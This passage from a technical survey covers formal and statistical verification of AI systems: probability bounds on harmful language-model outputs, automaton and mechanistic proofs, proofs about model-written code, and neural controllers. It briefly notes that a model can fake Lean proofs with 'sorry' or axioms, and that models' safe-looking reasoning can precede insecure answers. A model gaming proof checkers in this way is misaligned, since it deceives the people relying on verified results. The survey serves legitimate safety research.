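Nazeri and colleagues tested prompts with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens and responses of up to 128 tokens. With the same budget, ordinary sampling found no harmful response, so the Clopper–Pearson intervals started at zero and ended between about 4% and 28%. The guided search found positive lower bounds in nearly all settings, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

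These tiny lower bounds prove that the model can produce a harmful reply, and the search also returns examples that developers can use in training. But the method does not itself provide an upper bound, so it can never establish that a prompt is safe. If the lower bound is one in a million, the true rate could be one in a million or one in fifty.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts for each combination of two models and two tasks. It certified 12, 13, 6 and 20 prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 19, 18, 8 and 47. The comparison favors BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky only if the probability of a violation is above 10%. For harms with probabilities far below 10%, BEAVER's usual tolerance is too coarse, and the guided search is more useful.

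### Model checking on a shortened tree

Gross and colleagues had applied model checking, an established technique for verifying hardware and software, to the same tree in 2025. A model checker computes whether a logical formula holds for a system, given the system's possible states and the transitions between them. In their tool, LLMChecker, each partial text is a state, and adding a token is a transition with the probability that the language model assigns to that token. LLMChecker uses formulas in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express statements like "the probability that the text ever becomes biased towards men is below 1%".

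To limit the number of states, LLMChecker follows only the most probable next tokens. It adds tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. It assigns the remaining probability to a final state that represents all the other tokens.

Even so, the texts had to be very short, between 2 and 10 tokens. For five tokens from Mistral-7B, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, the tool built about 255,000 states. Building them took more than six hours, and checking one formula took another seven. The computed probability of text biased towards men was 3.65%. In another test, Gemma-7B continued the opening of the novel *Lolita* almost word for word with a probability of 33%, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

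These figures are exact for the shortened tree but not for the language model. With α = 0.8, the tree may lose 20% of the remaining probability at each step. After five steps, it may contain only 33% (0.8⁵) of the total, or less where the limit k takes effect. The 3.65% is therefore a lower bound, and the true value could be many times higher.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) adds the probability of the discarded branches to the result to obtain an upper bound. This gives the same kind of interval as BEAVER's. If the interval is too wide, the program expands the most probable discarded branches.

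In the first case study, a small model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens plans the steps for manufacturing a part. One version of the model got every plan in the test set right when it always chose the most probable token. It still assigned more than 9% of its probability to plans that this method never produces, which testing accuracy alone would not reveal.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, apply the shortened tree to chatbots and call the method bounded continuation analysis. They follow at most two tokens per step for eight steps, which gives at most 256 continuations. A second language model judges each one. All four models they tested refused all 100 harmful requests when the most probable token was always chosen. But the harmful continuations in the tree had a probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.002 to 0.004 for the other three.

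With α = 0.99, the tree would contain at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the probability if two tokens were always enough to reach 99%. Kapoor and colleagues note that the guarantee does not hold when they are not. The judge also has to recognize harm from eight tokens, which is often just enough to tell whether the model has started to comply. The method is better for comparing models than for bounding how often their full answers are harmful.

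### From one prompt to many

All these methods check the probabilities that a model produces for one prompt, including any standing instructions. If a user changes a word, the model computes new probabilities for every branch, and no part of the result carries over because the search doesn't examine how the probabilities depend on the prompt. The transformer verifiers described earlier cover a whole region of inputs, but only a single run of the network, whereas BEAVER covers many runs.

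A verifier can check every possible input when there are few of them, but this is impossible for open-ended prompts. The manufacturing planner accepts only 7,840 descriptions of a part. Spieker and colleagues built a separate chain of states for each description in their test sets and reported the share for which a requirement holds with at least a given probability.

Wadhwa and colleagues instead draw the 300 prompts for each task at random from a prompt distribution and use them to bound, with 95% confidence, the share of prompts in that distribution that BEAVER labels risky. For email, the lower bound is at least 42% for every model. For code, it ranges from 27% to 46%. For toxicity, it is between 83% and 90% for three models, but 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B.

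Only the lower limits bound the true share of risky prompts, because prompts that BEAVER left open count as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on code, the interval runs from 29% to 40%, but BEAVER left 143 prompts open, so up to 82% of the sampled prompts could be risky. The distributions are also narrow. The 4,096 prompts in the code distribution combine only 32 pieces of code with different instructions that push the model towards insecure completions.

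Reasoning models add another source of variation because they write a chain of reasoning, often a long one, before they answer. The chain is too long for BEAVER to search, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and applied BEAVER only to the answer after each chain. They wanted to know whether a safe chain leads to a safe answer, since people often judge a model's safety by reading its reasoning.

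For toxicity, a decision to refuse in the reasoning chain usually did not lead to a risky answer. After such decisions, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 6 of 103 cases for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 9 of 301 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. It certified the answer as safe in only 45 and 1 cases, respectively, because a refusal can continue in many phrasings that each fall below the tolerance.

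For code, some chains contained draft code that passed the oracle. BEAVER certified the answer as risky after 11 of 49 such chains for the first model and 80 of 164 for the second. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had passed because it stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then added. This suggests that the mismatch comes from incomplete drafts rather than from models often abandoning their own reasoning.

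## Proofs about simplified or reverse-engineered models

BEAVER and the statistical certificates rely on a model's outputs, and none of them proves a claim about every possible prompt. Some researchers still try to prove claims about a model's internals, but first they make the model easier to reason about. One approach replaces the transformer with a simpler machine called a weighted automaton. Another works out which algorithm a tiny transformer has learned and uses that to shorten the proof.

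### Why outputs alone are not enough

Agarwal and colleagues start from the limit mentioned earlier, that a black-box verifier, which can't inspect the model, may have to try every prompt that a claim covers. Suppose it has tried every prompt in a set D except one, and every response was acceptable. A second model could give the same responses to those prompts and an unacceptable response to the last one. The verifier's tests can't distinguish the two models. If it certified that the first model responds acceptably to every prompt in D, it would wrongly certify the second too, so it would not be sound.

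Agarwal and colleagues consider verification tractable only if D has a compact description, such as a grammar. But the argument above applies to any set, however short its description, so the verifier also needs information about the model that lets it check many prompts at once.

### Limits on sensitivity

Developers could provide such knowledge by training the model so that its output never changes quickly. A model f is K-Lipschitz if

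‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes, so a single run on an input x limits the output for a whole region around x. Agarwal and colleagues reject this method for language models, partly because it measures distances between embeddings rather than texts. LipsLev avoids that problem by using edit distance, but it does not yet work for transformers.

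Their other objections are harder to avoid. The layers' limits multiply, so a limit of 1.1 per layer becomes about 2,000 over 80 layers. A small K also prevents attention from switching sharply from one token to another, which a model must do to pick a single fact out of a long text. Agarwal and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained this way lost accuracy and gained only small certified radii, but ran none themselves.

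### What a weighted automaton is

A weighted automaton has a finite number of states, and each token moves it between states with a certain weight. The automaton below, an invented example, tracks whether a chatbot has said it is an AI.

| State | Ordinary word | Disclosure | End of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet disclosed | 0.5, same state | 0.3, go to "disclosed" | 0.2 |
| Disclosed | 0.5, same state | 0 | 0.5 |

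The response "ordinary word, disclosure, end" has the probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075. In general, several paths through the states can produce the same text, and the automaton adds up their weights:

f(w₁…wₙ) = λ · M(w₁) · … · M(wₙ) · μ

Here λ and μ list the starting and final weights of the states, and the matrix M(w) contains the weights for the token w.

This makes some questions about infinitely many responses easy to answer. Let u be the probability that a response ends without disclosure. Such a response either ends at the first step, with probability 0.2, or adds an ordinary word and returns to the same state, with probability 0.5, so u = 0.2 + 0.5u and u = 0.4. BEAVER would have to add up these responses one at a time. For more complicated properties, a verifier can combine the automaton with a second one that tracks the property.

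### From a transformer to an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite a single attention layer as a recurrent network, much as ARC-Tran does. The network keeps a running total of the attention weights and a running average of the values. When a token with score s and value v arrives, it computes

new total = old total + eˢ
new average = (old total · old average + eˢ · v) / new total

The published formulas divide by the total one time too many, which is easy to correct. More seriously, all the scores depend on the last token's query, so the network would need the last token before it could process the first. The second step is largely unaffected because it uses only the network's outputs, and it could equally use those of a deeper transformer.

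The second step builds a Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every beginning p and a column for every continuation s. Each entry is f(ps), the function's value on the combined text. In the example, all beginnings without a disclosure have the same row up to a constant factor, and so do all beginnings with one. The table therefore has two independent rows, one for each state of the automaton. By a 1961 theorem, a function has an automaton with finitely many states exactly when its table has finitely many independent rows.

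A transformer's table may have too many independent rows for a small automaton to represent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore limit beginnings and continuations to θ tokens each and use singular value decomposition to keep only the r strongest patterns in the table. They then calculate the automaton's weights from these patterns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, the table has 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, and computing each of its 6 × 10¹⁸ entries requires a run of the network.

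Agarwal and colleagues call this exponential growth a fundamental bottleneck and acknowledge that they have not implemented their method or tested it on real transformers. They present theorems, mostly with sketched proofs, and two algorithms. Other researchers had extracted automata in practice, but without this kind of guarantee. Wei, Zhang and Sun's *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022) did so for recurrent networks and measured how precisely the automata matched the networks on two datasets. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) applied the idea to transformers.

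### How the approximation error enters the guarantee

Let Q be the true distribution of the model's texts and A the automaton. Agarwal and colleagues bound the sum of the differences between them over all texts:

‖A − Q‖₁ ≤ ε + γ + 2δ

Here ε is the distance between the recurrent network and Q, γ is the automaton's total error on texts of up to θ tokens, and δ is the probability that a text is longer than that. If ε is 0, γ is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.04. If the automaton's weights also form a probability distribution, the automaton and the model can disagree about the probability of any event by at most 2 percentage points, half the bound. If the automaton violates a property with probability 0.1%, the model could violate it with probability up to 2.1%. Even if the automaton is proven never to violate the property, the model could still do so up to 2% of the time.

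For a chatbot, nearly all responses would be longer than any θ for which the table is small enough to compute, so δ would be close to 1. The bound would then guarantee nothing, because the distance between two distributions can never exceed 2. The term γ is also a problem because it adds up errors over all short texts. With 2.5 billion texts of two tokens, an error of one in a billion on each would add up to 2.5.

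Agarwal and colleagues also propose an identity test, which compares samples from a model with a known automaton and needs no access to the weights. If the test accepts, a verifier can reason about the automaton instead of the model. For responses of up to three tokens, the formula for the required number of samples gives roughly four trillion, ignoring constant factors. According to the theorem, the test accepts if the model's distance from the automaton is just below a threshold and rejects if it is just above, but no finite sample can guarantee this. The procedure underlying the test only separates distances below a third of the threshold from those above the threshold.

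### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a trained network carries out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used such an analysis to prove how accurate small transformers are. Each of their main models reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one single-head attention layer, plus the embeddings and the output matrix, with about 8,300 parameters in all. They trained 151 of these models, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

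The property to prove is a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (16.8 million) inputs. Unlike a robustness proof, it allows some wrong answers. It also doesn't depend on a random sample the way a statistical certificate does.

In these models, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

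The researchers used this knowledge to reduce the number of cases to check. Because attention computes a weighted average, the verifier only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on every such sequence made from the numbers in a given sequence, it is also right on the given sequence. Proofs that need less computation assume the worst case for several parts of the model separately instead of checking all combinations of three numbers. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

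| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with the cheapest bound on attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The last proof saves little computation on a model this small, but the computation it needs grows more slowly with model size. The first figure seems high, since counting the multiplications in a single run suggests a total at least 100 times lower. Even against that lower total, the proof based on three numbers would need about 10,000 times less computation.

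The advantage grows with the length of the input. Models that find the largest of 20 numbers have about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and running them all would take an estimated 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The proof based on three numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Small errors that add up

The proofs that need the least computation give loose bounds because the explanation leaves out parts of the model. An attention score comes from a product of four matrices. One pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next. When the researchers removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, what remained looked like random noise.

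Multiplying the four leftover matrices shows that the noise has little effect, but a short proof has to avoid this multiplication and assume the worst case. The table shows, for one model, the resulting limits on how much the noise can change the difference between two scores. On this scale, raising a number by one changes its score by about 7.

| Method | Limit | Equivalent change in the number |
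|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Combine separate limits for each matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the matrices' overall sizes | 2,732 | 390 |

With the third method, the verifier can't rule out that the model confuses 50 with 60. Replacing the limit of 5.7 with 97 reduced this model's proven accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%. The limit of 2,732 is useless, since the numbers only go up to 63.

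A rough calculation shows why the limits grow so fast. The sum of 32 terms, each randomly +1 or −1, is typically about 6 in size but can reach 32. Multiplying the four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, so the worst case is about 180 times the typical one. Bounds on deep networks loosen for a similar reason.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise cancels out. They suggest replacing worst-case limits with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, but the result would no longer be a proof.

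### Applying the method to other networks

The first compact proofs covered only attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (*Modular addition without black-boxes*, 2024) extended the approach to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. This let them bound the layer's numerical error without running the layer on every pair of numbers. The bound does not cover the whole model's accuracy.

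*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied 100 small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half.

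When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did not work as the explanation assumed. A proof based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks. Compact proofs can therefore expose gaps in an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to judge explanations. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues likewise see them mainly as a measure of understanding, and leave open whether the proofs can scale to larger models.

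### The original network or its replacement

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also use a simplified replacement, but their conclusion holds for the original network. They build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculate how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others. They then bound how much the original network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the correct answer leads by 3 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 2, the original network also answers correctly. The proofs of Gross, Agrawal and colleagues also apply to the original weights, because they assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. These proofs assume exact arithmetic, and the researchers leave rounding errors to future work.

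The automaton approach follows the same plan, with ‖A − Q‖₁ as the distance between replacement and original. Nobody has calculated a useful value of this distance for a real language model, so proofs about the automaton do not yet extend to the model it replaces.

Standard verifiers can also calculate such a distance. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a circuit, a part of a network that behaves almost like the whole. They remove components one at a time, as long as α,β-CROWN can prove that

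‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a region

To do this, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network that feeds both the same input. Then, if one label's score in the circuit exceeds another's by more than 2δ throughout the region, it is also higher in the full network. In their experiments on image models, tiny input changes made circuits found by sampling disagree with the full network. But the joined network contains the whole full network, so the method works only for networks that α,β-CROWN can handle.

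## Verifying code that language models write

Proving a property of a program that a language model wrote requires analyzing only the program, so the model can be any size and nobody needs access to its weights.

The rules of a programming language define exactly what each instruction does, so "this program never divides by zero" is a mathematical statement about every possible input and needs no interpretation. Researchers have proved statements like this about software for decades, but the proofs took so much work that few developers attempted them.

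### The generate-and-check loop

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. A person or a model writes a specification of what the program should do.
2. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A proof checker goes through the proof.
4. If a step fails, the software returns the error message to the model.
5. The model revises the program or the proof, and the checker tries again, until the proof passes or the budget runs out.

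Many projects verify model-written code with Lean or Rocq. These are proof assistants, languages in which people can write programs, mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Dafny is more automated. The programmer adds a specification to the code, and a solver searches for the proof.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. An invented proof step can waste computing time, but it can't get a false statement accepted, because a correct checker rejects the step and the model has to try again.

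A model can still exploit loopholes. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A model could "prove" anything by declaring it an axiom. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, therefore checked that the proofs in their tests contained neither.

### A strong and a weak specification

Suppose a function should return the largest number m in a list a[0], …, a[n−1]. Its specification has a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and postconditions, which the result must satisfy:

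precondition: n ≥ 1
postcondition 1: m ≥ a[i] for every i
postcondition 2: m = a[i] for some i

A model might write this program:

m := a[0]
for i from 1 to n − 1: if a[i] > m, then m := a[i]
return m

The precondition is necessary because an empty list has no a[0]. The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. The invariant here is that m is the largest number read so far. This holds at the start, when the program has read only a[0]. If it holds before a step, it also holds after it, because the program replaces m with the next number if that number is larger. The invariant therefore holds at the end, when the program has read the whole list.

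If the model had written < instead of >, the proof would fail in the case where a[i] is larger than m, because m would keep its old value. The error message would point to that case, and the model could correct the sign.

The argument covers lists of every length because each pass through the loop follows the same rule. This kind of argument doesn't work for a neural network, because every layer has different weights.

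The proof is only as useful as the specification, because a useless program can have a correct proof if the specification omits a postcondition. Without postcondition 1, the program "return a[0]" passes, although it returns 3 for the list 3, 9, 4. Without postcondition 2, a program can pass by adding up the absolute values of all the numbers, which gives 16 for the same list.

A small mistake can also make a specification impossible to satisfy. For example, "For every list, if n ≥ 1, then m is the largest number" is correct, but the empty list violates "For every list, n ≥ 1 and m is the largest number" whatever the program does.

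### Comparing code, specification and description

Clark Barrett, a Stanford researcher who helped develop the neural network verifiers Reluplex and Marabou, worked on this problem early. His group's method, *Clover* (2023), takes a program, annotations that formally specify it, and a docstring that explains it in ordinary language. It then checks whether each of the three agrees with the other two.

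Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations. In most of the other checks, GPT-4 writes one component from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. It compares docstrings using a language model, annotations using formal tools, and programs by running them on sample inputs.

Suppose the docstring says that the function returns the largest number in a list, but the annotations contain only postcondition 2, which requires the result to be in the list. Dafny then accepts "return a[0]". But if GPT-4 is given only the annotations, it will probably describe a function that returns some number from the list, which does not match the docstring.

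Only the checks by formal tools are proofs. A language model can misjudge whether two texts mean the same thing, and two programs can agree on every sampled input but differ on others. Clover also can't detect a misunderstanding that all three components share. If the user wanted the number furthest from zero but all three components describe finding the largest number, the program would still pass.

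### Allowing only valid tokens

Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is writing. As *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) sets out, a programming language can be treated as a set L of texts, namely all the valid programs. If the model has written the text s, the software accepts the next token t only if

s + t + w is in L for some continuation w

If the model draws a token that fails this test, the software discards it and draws again. For example, if the three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is invalid, the other two then have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Discarding invalid tokens is one of the restrictions on sampling that make a universal statement possible, in this case that every finished program is valid.

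Ordinary compilers can't perform the test because they expect a complete program. SynCode, from Gagandeep Singh's group at Illinois, checks unfinished code against a language's grammar, which covers rules such as matching brackets. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), which involved Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, also enforces type rules, which limit the kinds of value that can go in each place. Vechev's group had earlier built the neural network verifiers ERAN and DeepT.

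Types are harder to enforce than grammar, because code that has the wrong type so far may still be completed correctly. Suppose a program must store a number in n, the variable "name" contains text, and the model has written "n = name." so far. A simple rule would reject "toUpperCase()" as the next step because it gives text, but the model could go on to write "name.toUpperCase().length", which gives the number of characters. The software therefore has to search for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required one, and reject the token only if there is none.

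Constrained decoding provides only a modest guarantee. It would allow "return a[0]" in place of the correct program, because it returns the right type. If the model reaches its length limit before finishing, the result is only the beginning of a valid program.

### Benchmarks for verified code

Two benchmarks from 2025 cover the whole path from a description in English to a proven Lean program. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, adapted 161 programming exercises, each of which has four tasks:

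1. Write a formal specification from the description, without seeing the reference specification.
2. Prove that the two specifications are equivalent.
3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program satisfies the reference specification.

*VERINA* (2025) tests specifications less strictly. According to Sosso and colleagues, it first tries a language-model prover, which rarely reaches an answer, and then falls back on test cases and random inputs.

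The first results on CLEVER were poor. With 600 seconds per attempt, the best systems completed all four tasks for one exercise out of 161. They completed the two specification tasks for at most three exercises and the two program tasks for at most 14.

In 2026, Sosso and colleagues tested three AI agents on CLEVER. The agents could search Lean's mathematical library and read its error messages as they worked. The table shows how many exercises they solved.

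| Agent's model | All four tasks (of 161) | Program proved against the reference (of 161) | Same, faultless exercises only (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 104 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 105 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35 | 77 | 53 |

An extra round in which Claude wrote several specifications per exercise raised its total for all four tasks to 59. The improvement since 2025 comes from better tools and more time as well as newer models.

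The first column understates the agents' ability, because 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong. Sosso and colleagues found the faults, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Fifteen specifications used "and" in place of "if … then", as in the example above. Another 12 had errors involving Lean's operator precedence. Two exercises also depended on conjectures that were open at the time, one of them about the Collatz sequence.

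CLEVER's equivalence test can't catch all these faults. For specifications P and Q, it requires a proof that

for every program f: f satisfies P on all inputs exactly when f satisfies Q on all inputs

Two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, because both are always false. For example, "for every list, n ≥ 1 and m is the largest number" is equivalent to "for every list, n ≥ 1 and m is the smallest number". Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing specifications one input at a time, or requiring a program that satisfies each.

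Proving programs correct did not reliably expose the faults either. The three agents wrote programs and proved them correct for 34, 33 and 24 of the exercises with faulty references. They did so more often when the fault made the specification weaker. An earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18 of the 161 exercises.

Some descriptions also have more than one reasonable reading. In 13 exercises, the reference was sound, but none of Claude's specifications was equivalent to it. The readings usually differed on edge cases, as an empty list would be for the function above.

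When the agents could prove their programs against their own specifications, Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible exercises, or 96%. GPT-5.4 reached 90% and Kimi 75%. These figures count only specifications that match a defensible reading of the description, but the agents themselves judged which ones did. The researchers inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable. They conclude that CLEVER no longer challenges the best agents as its designers intended, and recommend moving from single functions to whole code repositories.

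### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported proofs about software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic turned the expected result of a test into a statement about all inputs:

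for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion

An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects to hold at a certain point in the program. A typical memory error is reading past the end of a list. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks. Claude wrote them in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs are about the compiled machine code rather than the source code, so a compiler error can't invalidate them.

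OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions has some 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. The proofs are too long for anyone to read in full, but the kernel checks them, so no one has to.

According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory. A failed proof can reveal such a bug, because the step that fails often corresponds to an input that triggers it.

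The guarantee has several limits besides the size of the input. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time (single-threaded programs) and have all their code in one file. The proofs assume a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. Most phones and personal computers use other types of processor, so they run different machine code from the same source code. Faulty hardware can also behave in ways that the model doesn't include. Claude failed to prove some targets, and some proofs apply only to versions that it had changed.

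Anthropic notes that formal verification used to require years of expert effort. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. The proofs for the 123 libraries took less effort, but they also prove less. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets a detailed specification, while the library proofs show that certain programs don't crash. By itself, that is a very weak specification, because a program that ignores its input and stops at once would meet it. This matters less for existing libraries, which people wrote to do something useful, than for new code. But a patch that prevented a crash by disabling a feature would also pass.

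The project also included stronger specifications. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The proof could not establish that this description matched real Python, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both Claude's interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

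### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind followed in November 2026 with proofs about Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between an agent that writes specifications under human guidance and a team of agents that write proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification, so the proving agents can't make their task easier by weakening the specification.

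The properties go well beyond the absence of crashes. They include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft. Cryptographers usually prove such properties for an idealized description of a protocol, but a programming error can break them in the actual software. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect these guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol implementation.

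The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and the rules for how the processor executes instructions. An error in the proof would make the check fail, but an error in the trusted lines could leave the proof valid and its conclusion wrong. The proofs also don't cover all of Signal's library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that they concern one small test program for conversations between two people.

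### Who did the work

Researchers known for neural network verification developed Clover and did part of the work on constrained decoding. CLEVER and its audit came mainly from university researchers in programming languages and theorem proving. AI companies produced the largest proofs.

The groups overlap. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who wrote the compact proofs about small transformers with several colleagues, also co-wrote Anthropic's report. Swarat Chaudhuri worked on both CLEVER and AlphaProof Code. But the methods come from software verification and theorem proving, and these proofs don't use bound propagation, the core of the neural network verifiers.

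### What a checked proof leaves open

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software package into formal models, mostly in Lean. The experiment led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that a run like this does not establish that the code is correct. A proof about a translation applies to the original only if the translation is faithful. The same problem arises when a weighted automaton replaces a transformer. Anthropic and DeepMind avoided most of this problem by working with machine code, although they still needed a model of the processor.

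Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but points out that people use "formally verified" for very different things, and that systems with this label can still have bugs. The label can mean that a library never crashes on inputs under 64 MB, or that it follows a published standard.

A proof about a program also does not limit the model's other behaviour. An agent can write a function proven to find the largest number and then delete the wrong file, or describe the function incorrectly to its user. The proof covers only the version of the program that the checker verified, so if the agent later changes a line, the new version needs its own proof.

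## Verifying neural controllers for physical systems

Proofs about neural controllers still concern the network itself, unlike proofs about model-written code. A controller takes the state of a physical system, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and outputs an action, such as a motor torque. Engineers call the controlled system the plant.

Most of the assumptions that fail for language models hold for neural controllers. The state is a short list of continuous numbers, and small networks are often enough. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that no controller in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verifying such systems, has more than 12 inputs or more than about a thousand neurons. The output property is also easier to state, because engineers defined stability and safety mathematically long before they used neural networks.

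### Lyapunov functions

Stability means that the system returns to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright. The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function, which resembles a measure of energy. Let g(x) be the state one time step after x, when the controller chooses the action, and let x* be the target. A function V proves stability on a region S if the state can never leave S and

V(x*) = 0
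V(x) > 0 for every other x in S
V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for every x in S

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V loses at least 10% of its value at every step and falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. Since V is zero only at the target, the state must approach the target.

The verifier has to check only a single step from every state in S, and the conclusion then holds for any number of steps because the same controller acts at each one. Loop invariants in programs rely on the same reasoning.

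Bound propagation needs a box of inputs B, but S usually has a curved boundary. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore define S as the part of B where V(x) < ρ and check that every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B

States with V(x) ≥ ρ lie outside S, so the verifier can ignore them. The last condition keeps the system from jumping out of the box into unchecked states. The researchers construct V so that it is automatically positive away from the target, and train it together with the controller.

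### A one-dimensional example

The following example simplifies one from Yang and colleagues to one dimension. The target is x = 0, the next state is x + 0.1u, and the controller chooses u = −x. Two ReLU neurons can compute this exactly, because −x = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). The next state is therefore 0.9x. With V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1, the verifier has to prove

D(x) = 0.81x² − 0.9x² ≤ 0

D(x) simplifies to −0.09x², but a verifier that bounds each operation separately doesn't make this simplification. For x between 0.5 and 1, interval bounds give at most 0.81 for the first term and at least 0.225 for the second, so the upper bound on D is 0.81 − 0.225 = 0.585.

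Linear bounds do better. The line through the endpoints of 0.81x² lies above that curve, and the tangent to 0.9x² at x = 0.75 lies below the other. Subtracting the tangent from the line gives

D(x) ≤ −0.135x + 0.10125

The right side reaches 0.034 at x = 0.5, which is still above zero, so branch and bound splits the range at 0.75. The new limits are −0.008 on the left half and −0.037 on the right, which completes the proof for this range. With interval bounds, repeated halving would need 19 pieces to complete the proof.

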